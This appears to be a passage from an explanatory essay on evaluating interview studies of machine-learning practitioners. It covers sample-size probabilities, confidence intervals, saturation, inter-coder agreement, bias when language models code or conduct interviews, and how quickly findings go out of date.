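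METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, where it interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined staff surveys, staffing data, computing use and the performance of unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence, much as readers of an interview study rely on the interviewer.

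### What a count of interviewees can show

Suppose a share *p* of practitioners follow some practice, and a team interviews *n* practitioners chosen at random. Each interviewee has a chance of 1 − *p* of not following it, so the chance that none of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one who does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share who follow the practice | 8 interviews | 12 interviews | 30 interviews | 53 interviews |
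|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 72% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 46% | 79% | 93% |
| 2% | 15% | 22% | 45% | 66% |

Thirty interviews, as at Apple, are therefore enough to find most habits that one practitioner in ten has. Eight interviews, as in Owen's study, would miss such a habit almost half the time. The formula also assumes that everyone who follows a practice mentions it. If only half do, a practice that 10% follow comes up as often as the formula predicts for one that 5% follow, so the second row of the table applies.

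Estimating how common a practice is takes many more participants than discovering that it exists. Eleven of the 30 Apple participants (37%) had trained models with quantisation built in. The 95% Wilson interval for an observed share *x* contains every true share *p* that differs from *x* by no more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the margin that 95% of random samples of *n* people would stay within. For 11 of 30, the interval runs from about 22% to 54%, so anywhere from a fifth to more than half of such specialists could have used the practice. For the 49 of 53 participants who reported data cascades, it runs from about 82% to 97%.

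Both calculations overstate how much a snowball sample can show, because they assume that interviewees are independent. People tend to name colleagues, who share tools, training and habits. In the extreme case, 30 interviewees come from ten teams of three, and everyone in a team works the same way, so the study has only ten independent draws. Its chance of finding a practice that 10% of teams follow drops from 96% to 65%. The interval around a share of 37% becomes about 15% to 66%.

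The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for how the Google team defined a data cascade. A stricter definition could push the figure below 82%.

### When to stop interviewing

Researchers seldom calculate how many interviews they need. Most say they stopped at saturation, the point where new interviews add little. They usually cite *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), in which Guest, Bunce and Johnson coded 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and recorded when each new label appeared. After 12 interviews they had created nearly nine tenths of the labels they would use, and the basic elements of their broadest themes had appeared after six. They concluded that 12 interviews are often enough to find the shared views of a fairly uniform group, but warned that a varied group would need more.

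In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (2016), Kelly Caine found that 12 was the most common sample size in papers from the 2014 CHI conference, which included experiments and prototype tests as well as interviews. By that standard, most of the studies of machine learning practitioners are large.

Braun and Clarke's *To Saturate or Not to Saturate?* (2021) objects to the idea that there is an interview after which nothing new remains to be found. In their method of analysis, researchers create themes by interpreting transcripts, and can create new themes from old material. In the Berkeley study of machine learning engineers, for example, Shankar's team replaced one of the three main themes two years after the first version, without interviewing anybody else.

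The objection has less force for practices. Whether engineers keep an old model in reserve is a fact about them, and researchers can run out of new facts to find. Suppose they stop after three interviews in a row bring nothing new. If one practice that 10% of people follow is still undiscovered, three random interviews will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). If ten such practices remain, and they occur independently, the chance of missing all of them is only about 4% (0.9³⁰). Saturation is thus fair evidence that no large number of practices remains undiscovered, but poor evidence that any particular practice does not exist.

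Research teams also use "saturation" to mean different things. Sambasivan's team recruited until saturation, and separately developed its labels until "a saturation point was reached". Hohman and colleagues also used the word to mean that participants had run out of new people to suggest.

### Whether two readers should agree

A reader can misinterpret a transcript, so a second reader provides a check. Researchers usually measure how well the two agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If *a* is the share of cases on which the readers agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

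Here is an invented example using the Google study's numbers. Two coders each decide that 49 of the 53 participants had experienced a data cascade. They agree on 47 people who had and two who had not, which is 49 cases, or 92%. But coders who say yes that often would agree on 86% of cases by chance, so kappa is only 0.46. Each coder finds four people who had not experienced a cascade, but only two people are on both lists.

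In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2019), McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte found that only about one in nine qualitative papers in their field from 2016 to 2018 measured agreement between the people labelling the data. They don't think every paper should. When researchers use labels as a step towards interpretation, it helps if two people notice different things, and high agreement may only mean that they share a blind spot. The case for measuring agreement is strong when other people will reuse the labels or when the paper reports counts, such as the Google team's 92%.

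### Language models as coders and interviewers

A language model can code interview transcripts in an afternoon, a job that takes two people weeks. Field and colleagues gave Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time, in separate sessions, so that one interview could not influence how it read the next. Claude picked each participant's position from set categories and could answer "unsure". The researchers published an example of the instructions but do not describe comparing Claude's choices with a person's.

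Random mistakes in analyzing interviews would mostly blur the results, but mistakes that depend on who is speaking are worse. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias* (2025), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found that language models' errors on interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. Simpler programs trained on careful human labels did better. The language models they tested are now several generations old, and current ones surely make fewer errors, but those errors can still depend on who is speaking.

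Field's charts group participants by type of employer, so errors that affect one group more than another would matter there. Suppose half the company researchers and half the academics expect companies to keep their best models secret, but academics hedge more, and the model marks a third of the academics who expect secrecy as unsure and none of the company researchers. The chart omits anyone whose opinion is unclear, so about 17 of every 100 academics disappear from it, and 33 of the remaining 83 expect secrecy. The chart would then show 50% of company researchers expecting secrecy but only 40% of academics, and this apparent disagreement would come entirely from how the two groups speak. A researcher could catch the error by coding about ten transcripts from each group by hand.

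*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) reports on interviews that Claude, an AI model, conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. With so many participants, the sampling error is less than three percentage points either way, far smaller than in any study by human interviewers described here, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between what people say and what they do. Some 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as helping them, and 35% as doing tasks for them. When Anthropic classified real conversations with Claude, the split was nearly even, with 47% helping and 49% doing tasks. The comparison is imperfect because one split counts people and the other counts conversations, and because users may do more work on an answer after they leave the chat. Still, people who like to think of themselves as in charge of their work have an obvious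 reason to say that AI helps them rather than does tasks for them.

### Answers that are old before they appear

Practitioners' answers also become outdated while researchers analyse them and reviewers read the paper. The Google interviews ended in July 2020, and the paper came out in May 2021. Apple's ended in July 2022, and the paper came out in May 2024. By then, the specialist's rule against compressing models to 4 bits after training had been wrong for large language models for well over a year. Field's interviews ended in September 2025, and the paper appeared online about six months later. One participant had assumed that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, which would make it about 2.8 times as long by the time the paper appeared.

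The delay between interview and publication does little harm to findings about rewards, blame or who talks to whom, because these change slowly. It does the most harm to advice about tools. It makes forecasts more useful, because readers can begin to check them by the time they are published.

### Checks for a reader

- Find out how the researchers know. If they write that practitioners "do" something, see whether anyone watched, looked at a record, or only heard about it.
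- Prefer answers about a particular occasion to answers about what usually happens, what caused it or how much faster it went.
- Read the interview questions, if the researchers published them, to see whether participants raised the point or the interviewer did.
- Look for the number of people approached as well as the number interviewed, and for who suggested whom.
- For any count, check what a person had to say to be included. Then work out the interval and assume that the real uncertainty is wider.
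- Where a count carries the argument, look for a second coder and a measure of agreement. If a language model did the coding, look for a comparison with human readers in each group.
- Go by the date of the last interview, and ask what has changed since.
- Look for somebody with a different reason to be wrong, such as the other side of the dispute, a log or a benchmark, who reports the same thing.
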